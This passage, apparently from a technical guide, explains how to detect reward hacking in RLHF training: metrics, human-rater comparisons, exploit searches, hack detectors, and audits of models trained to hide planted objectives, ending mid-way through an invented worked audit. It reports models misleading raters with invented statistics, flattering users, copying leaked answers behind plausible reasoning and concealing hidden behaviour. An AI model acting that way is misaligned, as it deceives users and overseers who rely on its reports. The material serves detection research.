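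The rent-seeking experiments give a rough estimate of how much of the unmatched reward the wording explains. The researchers removed features such as formatting, repeated sentences, stock phrases and disclaimers from the responses, then scored them again. These features explained 6% to 30% of the unmatched reward. Differences in length were associated with another 14% to 30%, though the two estimates overlap. Even a complete list of such features would therefore have left at least half of the unmatched reward unexplained. Perplexity and distinct-n measure these features only indirectly.

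A held-out reward model may, like the proxy, give high scores to lists or some kinds of gibberish. Statistics of wording, such as a count of lists or a perplexity score, have the advantage of not depending on any reward model's scores. The T5 hacks show why such statistics are worth keeping alongside a held-out score. But the useful statistics there were specific ones, and a steady distinct-n would not have ruled out a shift from paragraphs to lists.

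Distinct-n takes almost no compute, because it only involves counting. Measuring perplexity with an outside language model requires running that model on every response, so it takes about as much compute as a held-out reward model of the same size. In each rent-seeking run, the policy wrote about 307,000 responses for training and 30,000 for evaluation, so frequent checks added about a tenth to the number of responses. Panels of frontier models take more compute, and full best-of-n curves can too. Coste and colleagues needed about 700 hours on A100 GPUs to generate and score 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. However, scoring a few hundred responses at each checkpoint is enough to look for a divergence during training.

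## Asking human judges

When human ratings at every stage of training would cost too much, a gold reward model can replace them, but people can still judge a few checkpoints. They can look up a citation, run a program or notice a fault that no rubric mentions. However, most reward models are trained on human preferences, so people may overrate the same responses as the proxy reward model. Human ratings are most useful when the judges can check a response's content.

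### Setting up the comparison

A human comparison that could reveal reward hacking has five steps:

1. Choose prompts that training did not use. For each one, sample a response from the policy and one from the reference model, with the same settings.
2. Show the two responses in random order, without revealing which model wrote which.
3. Give the judges enough time, expertise and source material to check the content. Ask them which response is more accurate, and separately which one they prefer.
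4. Have several people judge some of the same pairs, to measure how often they agree.
5. Decide on the number of judgments and the correction for length before looking at any results.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) includes an example that shows why judges should be asked about accuracy separately. A Reddit user had written about her anxiety over shopping for a wedding dress. One summary attributed doubts to her that she had not expressed, while the other was accurate but missed the main point of the post. Four labelers preferred the inaccurate summary and three preferred the accurate one.

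The same project used a logistic regression to correct for length. Given which models wrote two summaries and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths, the regression predicted which summary a labeler would prefer. Setting that logarithm to zero gives the expected preference between summaries of equal length. The correction lowered the trained models' win rate against human-written summaries by about 5 percentage points, but the larger model still won about 65% of the time. Reporting both the raw and corrected win rates is best, because padding may itself be a form of reward hacking.

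Several judges are only somewhat more reliable than one. In the project's training data, single labelers agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority vote of three labelers agreed with them 77% of the time. The researchers also included comparisons between a baseline model's summaries and human-written ones in most batches to check whether the labelers' standards were drifting.

### How many judgments are enough

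Small improvements take many judgments to detect. If p is the probability that a judge prefers the policy's response, the number of judgments needed is about

n = 2.63 / (p − 0.5)²

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives the formula n = 2.63/(p − 0.5)², where p is the true win rate and n is the number of judgments needed, not counting ties. This n gives a 90% chance of detecting a difference from a 50% win rate at the 5% significance level. The constant 2.63 is (1.96 + 1.28)²/4, where 1.96 and 1.28 are the normal-distribution values for the significance level and the chance of detection. A true win rate of 56% requires about 731 judgments, 60% requires 263, and the 70.5% that Motwani and colleagues report for their new method requires 63.

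*Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) found that human evaluations of summaries typically used 50 to 100 samples. When two systems' scores on a standard word-overlap metric differed by 1 to 2 points, 100 samples gave only about a 20% chance of detecting the difference, and 500 gave about 50%.

RAFT's 44-to-32 win over the less penalized PPO model has the same problem. It is based on 76 decisive judgments, but reliably detecting a true win rate of 58% would take about 420. Two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in five.

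A result that is not statistically significant is weak evidence that training did no harm. If people actually prefer the policy's responses only 44% of the time, a test with 100 judgments would miss this decline nearly four times in five.

Lee suggests estimating the win rate from a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments, but the estimate is rough. A 56% win rate over 50 judgments is consistent with true rates from about 42% to 70%. It is safer to decide in advance the smallest difference that would matter. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls this the minimum detectable effect and uses it to calculate how many questions an evaluation needs.

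The formula also assumes that judgments are independent, which is not true when several people judge the same pair. If two judges agree 72% of the time and each response wins about half the time, their judgments have a correlation of 0.44. With three judges per pair, the required number of judgments grows by a factor of 1 + 2 × 0.44, or 1.88. Detecting a 56% win rate then takes about 1,370 judgments on 460 pairs, instead of 731 judgments on 731 pairs. Giving most pairs to one judge and only a subset to several is a more efficient way to estimate the average win rate.

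### When more optimization made summaries worse

Stiennon and colleagues used human comparisons to measure overoptimization two years before the experiments with gold reward models. They used PPO to train GPT-3-style models to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens, with a reward model trained on labelers' choices.

To find out how far they could optimize the reward, the researchers trained several policies against an earlier version of the reward model, with KL penalties of different strengths. Labelers compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. With heavier optimization, the reward model predicted further improvement, but labelers liked the summaries less. Eventually its predictions became anti-correlated with the labelers' preferences.

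The paper prints summaries from a policy with a KL divergence of 250 nats. They still convey roughly what each post is about, but they repeat the same odd phrases, such as "stubbornly postponees", "negatively effecting" and "pls halp".

Perplexity under the reference model would have exposed this policy, although the paper does not report it. Since entropy cannot be negative, the logarithm of that perplexity is at least the KL divergence per token. A KL divergence of 250 nats over a 48-token summary is 5.2 nats per token, so the perplexity must have been above 180. The repeated phrases would probably also have lowered distinct-n across prompts.

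But this was an extreme case. The project's final policies, which labelers liked, had KL divergences of only 14 and 18 nats. The paper reports neither perplexity nor distinct-n for the overoptimized policies, so we can't tell whether those metrics would have changed noticeably when labelers began to like the outputs less.

### Fluency and copying in the same project

The project's researchers directly tested whether probability under a language model predicts human preferences. They took pairs of summaries written by the same model and checked how often different measures favored the one a labeler preferred. Choosing at random would match the labeler 50% of the time.

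| Model that wrote the summaries | Another labeler | Reward model | Log-probability | Copying from the post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, 1.3 billion parameters | 68.6% | 70.8% | 61.9% | 58.0% |
| Supervised, 6.7 billion parameters | 70.8% | 69.7% | 54.3% | 56.4% |
| Trained on human feedback, 6.7 billion parameters | 60.4% | 62.3% | 47.3% | 52.7% |

Log-probabilities from the larger supervised model somewhat predicted labelers' preferences between summaries from the smaller supervised model, but did not predict their preferences between summaries from the policy trained on human feedback. The reward model still agreed with labelers about as often as labelers agreed with each other.

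Length explains part of this result. The researchers used the log-probability of the whole summary, which tends to favor short texts, while labelers slightly preferred longer ones. Perplexity, which averages over tokens, might have done better.

Measures of copying and fluency were also of little use for judging the final policies. Labelers preferred both trained models to their supervised versions, but the share of a summary's two-token sequences that matched the post in order rose from 49.0% to 53.3% for the smaller model and fell from 48.9% to 46.0% for the larger one. Labelers gave every model a high coherence score, and their overall ratings depended much more on whether a summary covered the important information than on coherence.

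### When approval rises but correctness does not

Labelers can check a short summary against a short post, but with longer material they may approve a wrong answer because it sounds convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks with known correct answers.

The first task used QuALITY, which has questions about passages that average 5,000 tokens. A version of LLaMA-2-7B chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it against two reward models, one learned from human judgments of such arguments and the other from general chatbot preferences. The second task used programming problems from the APPS benchmark. The reward was 1 if the program passed the problem's two simplest tests, because the raters tended to check programs with a few simple tests.

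Thirty-five raters with experience in reading and question-answering had three minutes to judge each QuALITY answer and could consult the passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. The raters did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training, and they earned more for correct judgments.

The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that raters accepted as correct. The researchers calculated it on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

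| Task and reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | False positives before training | False positives after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| APPS, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. With the task-specific reward model, raters' overall error rate on QuALITY rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, worse than guessing.

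The raters used the full three minutes on QuALITY both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model, so they did not put in less effort after training. But most people would need about 15 minutes to read a 5,000-token QuALITY passage.

The trained model supported wrong answers with invented statistics, selective quotations and more consistent arguments. Its incorrect programs were harder to read because they had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. One such program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full test suite.

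Wen and colleagues do not report perplexity or distinct-n, so we can again only infer whether these metrics would have stayed flat. Their results do show that the raters' approval was not enough to establish that the model had improved.

### The dispute over these results

Other researchers later examined the code and argued that training had been unrealistic. On QuALITY, the policy received only the first 482 tokens of each passage. Using GPT-4o, they found that about 86% to 89% of these shortened passages lacked enough information to answer the questions. The reward models received none of the passage, so they could not check arguments against it. Under these conditions, a policy can get more reward by sounding convincing but has little opportunity to learn to answer correctly.

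The critics first used the general reward model to reproduce the original pattern, in which the proxy reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave both the policy and the reward model the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 8B, and had the policy reason before answering. With these changes, accuracy rose to more than 70%, compared with about 50% in the original experiment, and the reward hacking disappeared.

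Access to the passage greatly affected accuracy, but it does not fully explain why the hacking disappeared. When the critics kept the new model and prompts but again withheld most of the text, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The change of model or prompts must therefore also have helped remove the hacking.

The critics did not repeat the human evaluation, test a corrected version of the task-specific reward model, or rerun the programming experiment. They found that the experiment's code shortened about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. They suspected that these limits encouraged dense, hard-to-read code but doubted that the limits explained most of the effect.

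The original team replied that it had deliberately used flawed rewards. It said it withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have too little time to check a long document, and added that many training systems shorten their inputs. The team still described the deception as unintended, because it had not told the model to deceive people or directly rewarded it for doing so.

The critique greatly weakens the claim that ordinary training produces this effect, at least on QuALITY. But the raters still accepted many more wrong answers from the trained models. The experiment is best read as a demonstration of how human approval can fail when the reward is flawed and the raters have little time.

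*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar gap between satisfaction and truthfulness. Training on human feedback greatly increased the share of the model's responses that received the highest satisfaction rating, to more than 80%. But on the Marketplace benchmark, the model used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims, and true but misleading statements after training.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

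People can also approve of a response because it flatters them. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT excessively agreeable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's checks before the release:

- Offline evaluations, which included tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good. None of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy.
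- A trial with a small number of users suggested that they liked the new model.
- Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and did not explicitly identify sycophancy.

OpenAI released the update because of the positive user results, and later called this the wrong decision. The rollout finished on April 25. By April 27, the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and it began restoring the previous version on April 28. Besides flattering people, the updated model had validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

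The user trial was not fully independent of the training reward. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI's user trials measure the same kind of feedback, so a model trained to get more thumbs-up ratings could do well in the trial without giving better advice. OpenAI believes the added reward and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

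Training can turn a slight preference for agreement into a strong tendency to agree. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that light optimization makes a model more likely to endorse a user's belief if the starting model's responses that endorse it earn more reward on average than those that don't.

For example, suppose 40% of a model's responses agree with a mistaken user before fine-tuning, and these responses earn 0.2 points more reward than the rest. If reward does not vary within either group, the best policy under a KL penalty with weight β multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.2/β). Agreement rises to 45% of responses when β is 1, and to 83% when β is 0.1. Human judges who also prefer agreement would see this as an improvement.

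OpenAI's first response, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, included plans to let more users test models before release. Users in the trial already liked the update, so more testers would help only if they were asked the right question. OpenAI's later account adds more relevant changes, such as specific tests for sycophancy and a commitment to block releases over behavioral concerns even when user trials look good.

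### Predicting human gains before training

Human ratings can also help to assess a proxy before anyone optimizes against it. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, start with a set of texts that at least two people have rated. They score the texts with the proxy and estimate how much the average human rating would rise if high-scoring texts became slightly more common. For a KL divergence of K nats, the predicted gain is

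A√K + BK

The constant A measures how closely the proxy tracks human ratings. It is the product of √2, the correlation between the proxy and the human ratings, and the standard deviation of the human ratings. The constant B describes how the gain bends as optimization increases, and a negative B means the gain is starting to level off. The formula has the same shape as the best-of-n curve that Gao and colleagues fitted, but its constants come from ratings collected before optimization.

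Suppose the human ratings have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 with the proxy. Then A is 0.71. If B is −0.5 and K is 0.10, the predicted gain is 0.22 − 0.05, or 0.17 points.

The researchers estimated A and B from 30% of the texts in several datasets and tested the predictions on the rest. In SummEval, a collection of rated summaries, they used one person's ratings as the proxy and the other raters' average rating as the measure of quality. At 0.10 nats, the average gain was 0.215 points and the average prediction error was 0.017. Leaving out B raised the error to 0.031. With GPT-4o's scores as the proxy, the average gain was 0.068 and the error was 0.012.

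These tests reweighted existing texts and did not train a model. A separate test trained a model with DPO, but it measured quality with a second reward model rather than human ratings, and the gain was about half of what reweighting the same responses would have achieved. The method therefore still needs a test against human ratings of a trained policy.

Its range is also very limited. Choi and colleagues checked their main predictions up to 0.10 nats, while choosing the better of two responses already produces a KL divergence of about 0.19 nats. Stiennon and colleagues' final summarization policies reached 14 and 18 nats. A prediction of a small or negative gain is a useful warning about the proxy, but a favorable prediction at 0.10 nats can't rule out overoptimization later in training.

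Rating 300 texts a second time takes only 300 more judgments, and researchers can reuse them to compare several proxies on the same texts. In SummEval, a second expert rating reduced the average error in B from 0.062 to 0.043. But repeated ratings reduce only random error. If all the raters overrate flattering answers, the predicted gain will include that bias.

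## Searching for the exploit directly

Human judges usually see a random sample of responses, which may contain few or no examples of an exploit. Adversarial inspection is a search for an exploit the policy may have learned. The searcher looks where an exploit is most likely to appear, then tests whether the reward depends on it.

Suppose a policy has written 2,000 responses and 20 of them contain an exploit. Someone who reads 50 at random has only about a 40% chance of seeing one. But if ten of the 20 are among the 50 responses with the highest reward, someone who reads those 50 will see ten. The share of exploits in such a selection, 20% in this case, is a poor estimate of how common they are among all responses, where the rate is 1%. After finding an exploit, the searcher still has to count it in a random sample to estimate its rate.

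### Reading the most suspicious responses

The easiest search reuses the proxy reward scores from training. The searcher sorts the fine-tuned model's responses by score and reads the top 50 or so, alongside the starting model's highest-scoring responses to the same prompts. Anything common in the fine-tuned model's list but rare in the starting model's is a candidate exploit.

Sorting responses by reward works poorly when many get full marks, as in the experiment with science rubrics. It can then help to put the proxy's scores and a held-out reward model's scores on a common scale and read the responses where the proxy's score is higher by the most. Some of these gaps will come from the held-out model's mistakes. An exploit that both models overrate will not stand out in this comparison, but it may still appear in the list sorted by reward.

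Readers also need enough information to judge what they read. Someone who did not know about the counterfeit vase would see nothing wrong with the reply assuring a museum curator that all was well before a gala.

### Testing whether a feature earns reward by itself

The next step is to list features that became more common during training, such as apologies, citations or bullet points. An increase alone is weak evidence of reward hacking, because better answers may also contain more citations. A direct test is to add the feature to ordinary responses without improving them, then check whether their scores rise.

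*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* describes a reward model that overrated apologies and a policy that kept exploiting this flaw until training collapsed. Researchers could test for the flaw by adding a needless apology to 100 ordinary answers. Suppose the reward rises by 0.8 points on average and the changes have a standard deviation of 1.5. The standard error is then 0.15, so chance cannot plausibly explain the rise. Since the apology adds nothing useful, the reward model is overrating it.

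This test requires no new responses from the policy, but it can miss features that earn reward only in combination. A false claim to have checked the facts might raise the score of a long, detailed answer but not a short one. Researchers should therefore edit responses that resemble the policy's own. For flaws that a simple edit cannot create, such as reversed reasoning, they can use matched pairs like those in RewardHackBench.

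### Closing the suspected loophole

If the suspected flaw is in the scoring, researchers can correct it and score the same responses again, as with the regraded science answers and the secure tests for code. If the flaw is in the prompt, they have to remove it and have the policy generate new responses.

In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) tested for both kinds of flaw by training language models on mathematics problems with one of two loopholes. In some runs, the correct answer appeared before the question, where it looked like a problem number. In others, the checker accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer.

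One problem asked for the largest number of carrots a horse could earn by moving around a chessboard. The number before the question was 0. The trained model worked through the moves, calculated a profit of 2 carrots, then argued that the horse would always pay more than it earned and answered 0. The argument contradicts the calculation, but it reads like an ordinary correction.

The researchers counted a response as a hack if it earned the reward only because of the loophole. To detect exploits of the flawed checker, they regraded the same response with a correct checker. To detect copying of leaked answers, they replaced the number before the question with a wrong one and had the model try again. A model that copies the number will then fail, while one that solves the problem should still succeed. The starting model should take the same test, because a misleading number might also confuse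 a model that is trying to solve the problem.

### Prompting for cases where the exploit would pay

Some exploits rarely appear on ordinary prompts. To find them, researchers can write prompts for which the proxy reward and the true objective favor different responses. To test for flattery, they can ask a question twice, once neutrally and once with the user stating a false belief. To test whether a coding model exploits weak tests, they can give it a problem with no valid solution and check whether it reports this.

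The starting model should get the same prompts, since it may already flatter users. The number of prompts matters too. If the policy uses the exploit on 1% of prompts of a certain kind, testing 300 of them gives a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

This search takes more work than the others because someone has to write new prompts, generate new responses and grade them. Language models can do much of this, but only if they can detect reward hacks.

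### How well language models recognize hacks

*RH-Detect* tests this by combining parts of eleven public datasets into a benchmark with 92,761 rows. Nearly three-quarters of the rows are multiple-choice questions. The main results cover only 5,021 free-form responses from six of the datasets. Each detector read a prompt and a response, including any tool use, and estimated the probability that the response was a hack.

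The table shows the accuracy of four of the six detectors, at a threshold of 50%, on a mix of hacks and clean responses.

| Type of hack | Responses | Qwen 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Llama 4 Maverick | GPT-5 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the code that computes the reward | 334 | 99.1% | 99.7% | 99.4% | 57.8% |
| Exploiting style, such as length or keywords | 2,261 | 95.3% | 94.7% | 91.3% | 66.2% |
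| Passing a check without solving the task | 1,976 | 90.5% | 91.7% | 86.8% | 85.6% |
| Deception | 407 | 90.9% | 92.1% | 90.6% | 90.4% |
| Interfering with the test environment | 43 | 72.1% | 67.4% | 72.1% | 79.1% |

The last row has too few examples to rank the detectors. GPT-5 Nano scores low on the first two types partly because it raises many false alarms.

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when hacks are rare. Qwen 3.5 Flash was correct on 93.1% of all responses and wrongly flagged 3.5% of clean ones. If about half the responses were hacks, these figures imply that it caught roughly 90% of them. Suppose a policy writes 10,000 responses, of which 1% are hacks. At the same rates, the detector would flag 90 of the 100 hacks and about 350 clean responses, so only about one in five flagged responses would be a hack. Reviewing the flagged responses would still be more useful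 than reviewing a random sample, in which about one in a hundred would be a hack.

Hacks were harder to detect in long records of tool use. On the two datasets that contain such records, MALT and TRACE, Qwen 3.5 Flash was correct 80.2% of the time, compared with 96.1% on the other four. For the four strongest detectors tested on all six datasets, the share of hacks caught was 25 to 28 percentage points lower on MALT and TRACE than on the others. The datasets also differ in their tasks and labels, so length and tool use may not explain the whole gap.

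Detection accuracy also depends on which parts of the transcript the detector reads. Removing the model's reasoning made Qwen 3.5 Flash slightly worse at separating hacks from clean responses, but made a much smaller Qwen detector better. Having a weak model choose excerpts for a strong detector reduced accuracy.

Training a detector on known hacks does not guarantee that it will recognize new ones. The researchers fine-tuned the small Qwen detector on five of the six datasets and tested it on the sixth, repeating this for each dataset. They measured AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random hack a higher score than a random clean response. Guessing would score 0.5. Average AUROC rose from 0.859 to 0.895, but on one dataset it fell from 0.869 to 0.729. A version trained on the multiple-choice questions scored 0.999 on such questions and 0.492 on free-form responses.

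### Measuring how much reasoning the model needs

A detector that reads the transcript can miss a hack when the written reasoning looks sound, as in the chessboard problem. Wang, Joshi and colleagues therefore measured how much of its reasoning a model needs to earn the reward. They assumed that an exploit usually takes less work than doing the task.

They cut off the model's reasoning at several points, made it answer immediately, and calculated the average proxy reward at each point. They then plotted the reward against the share of the reasoning completed and measured the area under the curve.

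In a hypothetical example, an honest model earns average rewards of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 1 after 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its reasoning. The area under the straight lines joining these points is 0.35. A model that copies a leaked answer might earn 0.8 with no reasoning and 1 at every later point, for an area of 0.975. The researchers flagged a response if its area exceeded the starting model's average.

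They compared this method with language models that checked the full reasoning for signs of hacking. These monitors had 72 billion parameters for mathematics and 32 billion for code. Results are F1 scores, with a maximum of 1, which combine the share of hacks that a method flags with the share of its flags that are correct.

For a 3-billion-parameter model trained with leaked answers, the new method scored close to 1 on mathematics, while the monitor leveled off near 0.7. On code, the method scored about 0.6 and the monitor scored below 0.1. The method also scored above 0.8 on mathematics when only part of the training data had a loophole.

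Two general training statistics, reasoning length and KL divergence, did not reveal the hacking. They changed in similar ways in models that learned to hack and in models trained without a loophole. Neither is perplexity or distinct-n, but this is one of the few experiments that tracked such statistics alongside a confirmed hack.

The researchers also tried using the method to find loopholes. They sorted responses into two groups by the area under the curve and asked a language model to compare them. The model correctly identified the leaked answers. However, the researchers had already told it that hacking cases typically had hints at the start of the question, so the test does not show that the method can reveal an unknown loophole.

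A model can show low effort without hacking, for example when it knows the answer to an easy question at once but still writes a long explanation. Wang, Joshi and colleagues suggest measuring this effect on questions known to have no loophole. The method also cannot assess a model that writes no reasoning, and one of their small coding models stopped writing any once it had learned to hack. If the starting model already uses leaked answers, the threshold will be too high.

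*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) lists questions with few possible answers as a natural source of hacks, because a model can exploit the small set of options and still write plausible reasoning. Wang, Joshi and colleagues likewise found that models relied less on their written reasoning after training on multiple-choice questions.

### Early signs during training

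All these searches work best once the exploit is common enough to find. To test whether warning signs appear before then, EleutherAI fine-tuned the language model GPT-OSS-20B on solutions that exploited flawed code checkers, then tracked kinds of exploit that were not in the training examples.

Rare exploits take many samples to observe, so the researchers used importance sampling. They started the model's reasoning with text that made an exploit more likely, then corrected for how unlikely the model was to write that text itself. Suppose a second model writes the opening text, and the model under test is 1/10,000 as likely as the second model to write it. If 20% of the resulting solutions are exploits, the estimated rate is 0.2 × 1/10,000, or 20 per million responses.

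The table compares these estimates with the rates that the researchers observed when they sampled normally.

| Checkpoint | Estimated exploits per million responses | Observed exploits per million responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 290 |
| 15 | 0.05 | 4,500 |
| 44 | 12,000 | 66,000 |
| 100 | 1,100,000 | 440,000 |

The early estimates were too low by a factor of several hundred to 100,000 because the opening texts missed the most common routes to an exploit. A low estimate therefore cannot show that a training run is safe. Some later estimates were impossibly high, at more than one exploit per response.

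The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. The researchers used the slope over the first few checkpoints to predict whether a given kind of exploit would eventually appear in more than 10% of responses. By about step 14, the slope perfectly separated the six cases where this happened from the ten where it did not. But eight of those ten came from models that had not been trained on exploits, which made the task much easier. The experiment also used supervised fine-tuning, so the indicator still needs to be tested in reinforcement learning.

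The early exploits looked accidental. At checkpoint 15, the reasoning behind 62.5% of them contained no words such as "exploit", "cheat" or "bypass". By checkpoint 44, that share had fallen to 16.7%. Searching the reasoning only for such words would have missed most of the early exploits.

### Inspecting internal representations

Researchers can also look for hacks in the numbers a neural network computes as it processes a response. In *InfoRM*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model that compresses each response into a vector before scoring it. They trained the model to keep information that predicts human preferences and discard the rest. When they plotted the vectors, most responses that GPT-4 had labeled as hacked lay far from the starting model's responses.

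The Cluster Separation Index groups the policy's responses into clusters and finds the distance from each cluster's center to the nearest response from the starting model. It then multiplies each distance by the number of responses in the cluster and adds the results.

For example, if 100 responses form one cluster at a distance of 0.5, the index is 50. If ten of them move to a separate cluster at a distance of 6, the index becomes 90 × 0.5 + 10 × 6, or 105. The index also grows with the number of responses, so comparisons require samples of equal size.

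In a run with an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. It remained much lower when InfoRM supplied the reward. This suggests that the index can show when to stop training. The labels are a weak point, because the researchers told GPT-4 to look for excessive caution, departures from the user's request, and repetitive or meaningless text, and some of these symptoms would also show up in surface metrics. The method also requires a reward model like InfoRM, since outliers in ordinary reward models' vectors had little connection with hacking.

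A later version, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025), reports the share of responses that are outliers. It measures how far each response is from the starting model's responses, allowing for how widely those vary in each direction, and flags the response if the probability of a distance that large is below a threshold such as 1%. The researchers found the same pattern of outliers with four language models and 15 datasets.

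Outlier measures may still miss a policy that only changes how often it gives certain normal answers. In the earlier example of the missing caveat, each of the policy's answers would lie among the starting model's answers, so none would be an outlier.

The study with the apology exploit examined the policy's own hidden states, the vectors it computes for each token. The researchers sorted responses by hand into eight hacked and eight normal ones for each prompt, then averaged the final layer's vectors over each response. The average cosine similarity was 0.67 between two hacked responses and 0.75 between two normal ones, but only 0.45 between a hacked and a normal response.

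The hidden states therefore contain information that separates the two groups, at least for hacks that people can already recognize. The study does not report how many hacks a detector based on hidden states would catch or how many false alarms it would raise. If the exploit is an apology, counting apologies might work just as well.

### Audits of planted objectives

To measure how often a search succeeds, researchers can plant a behavior in a model and ask others to find it. In 2025, Anthropic had four teams investigate a model that it had trained to exploit the biases of reward models and to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found the hidden objective. Anthropic later built an open version of the model, and automated testing did not find its objective. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025),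 an automated investigator found seven of ten planted behaviors.

*AuditBench* provides a larger test, with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers planted one of 14 behaviors in each version, then trained it not to admit the behavior. Several behaviors resemble reward hacks, such as flattery, agreeing with mistaken users, and writing code that returns fixed results for known tests. However, the researchers planted them using example conversations or written descriptions, not a flawed reward.

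The investigator, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best additional tool, which generated many varied inputs for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools for inspecting internal representations helped with some models but were less effective overall.

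Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged over the tools, the success rate ranged from 51.3% for the easiest group to 22.2% for the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A search method that works on one set of planted behaviors may work much worse on another.

The agent's success also depended on the choice of scenarios. Using ordinary chat, it discovered in 17 of 64 investigations that a model deferred to mistaken users. With summaries of conversations from another auditing tool, it discovered this in 41 of 64. But the same summaries reduced its successes at finding a planted concern for animal welfare from 60 to 37. Agents that read the summaries asked fewer questions of their own and often pursued the tool's suggestions.

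Some agents had the right evidence but misread it. In models trained to write code that returns fixed results, one tool highlighted internal features related to the input and output formats of programming problems. The agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and did not test whether the models' code returned fixed results. Someone who suspected that exploit could have checked for it with a few suitable problems.

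These results may not apply directly to a policy that has hacked its reward. Its exploit may be easier to find if the policy has not learned to conceal anything. But Sheshadri and colleagues note that behaviors that emerge more diffusely during training may be harder to find than narrowly planted ones.

### What an unsuccessful search shows

A search detects a hacked policy only if its list of suspected exploits includes the one the policy learned and its tests reveal that exploit. Suppose the list covers 70% of the exploits that policies learn, and the tests find 90% of those. The search's sensitivity is then 0.7 × 0.9, or 63%. If 30% of policies are hacked and the search has no false positives, finding no exploit lowers the probability that a policy is hacked from 30% to about 14%.

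Testing more thoroughly for the listed exploits adds little. Even if the tests found every exploit on the list, the chance would fall only to about 11%, because 30% of exploits are not on the list. Expanding the list to cover 90% of exploits, while keeping the original tests, would lower the chance to about 8%.

The success rates from *AuditBench* would give a weaker result. A search that found nothing would lower the chance of a hack from 30% to about 22% if it used ordinary chat, and to about 15% if it used the best tool. These figures again assume no false accusations. *AuditBench* cannot test that assumption, because every model in it has a planted behavior.

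"We found no reward hacking" could mean that someone read 20 responses or that a team ran thousands of targeted tests, so a report of an unsuccessful search should list the exploits it covered, the number of prompts for each, and how the model behaved on the same prompts before fine-tuning. To estimate how sensitive their search is, researchers can have a colleague train one copy of the model on a flawed reward and another on a sound one, and then search both themselves without knowing which is which. Repeating this with several flaws would also show how often the search finds an exploit that was not on its list.

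## Combining the checks: a worked example

No single check is sensitive enough to rule out reward hacking, so developers have to combine several. It makes sense to start with the cheap ones, because their results show where to spend money on the expensive ones. The audit below is invented, including its error rates.

A team trains a 7-billion-parameter assistant for 600 steps, with rewards from a language model that scores responses using a rubric. The average reward rises from 0.60 to 0.85. Perplexity ends within 3% of its starting value, and distinct-2 within 5%. The team wants to know whether it can report the gains as real.

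### Setting the rule first

Before looking at any results, the team decides to count a result as reward hacking if at least a fifth of the rise in reward, or 0.05 points, comes from features that human reviewers find worthless. The threshold is arbitrary, but setting it in advance stops the team from choosing one that suits the results.

The choice of thresholds can greatly change the estimate of when a hack began. In the experiment with planted flaws, Wang, Hao and colleagues dated each hack to the first step at which both the reward from the flaw and the share of top-scoring responses exploiting it crossed preset thresholds. Across the 12 pairs of thresholds they tried, the estimated start ranged only from step 91 to step 95 for one exploit in health answers, but from step 301 to step 443 for the format exploit.

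The team assumes a 30% chance of a hack before the first check.

### The audit

The first check measures surface metrics at 13 checkpoints, one every 50 steps, using the same 500 held-out prompts and sampling settings each time. Perplexity under an outside model rises from 7.40 to 7.60, distinct-2 falls from 0.43 to 0.41, and average length rises from 200 to 214 tokens. The model passes. If 60% of hacked models and 90% of sound ones pass, as in the first section's example, this result lowers the chance of a hack from 30% to 22%. An alarm would have raised it to 63%, and the team would have read the outputs at once.

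Next, a held-out judge from another company scores the responses without seeing the training rubric.

| Step | Training judge | Held-out judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 150 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| 300 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| 450 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 600 | 0.85 | 0.63 |

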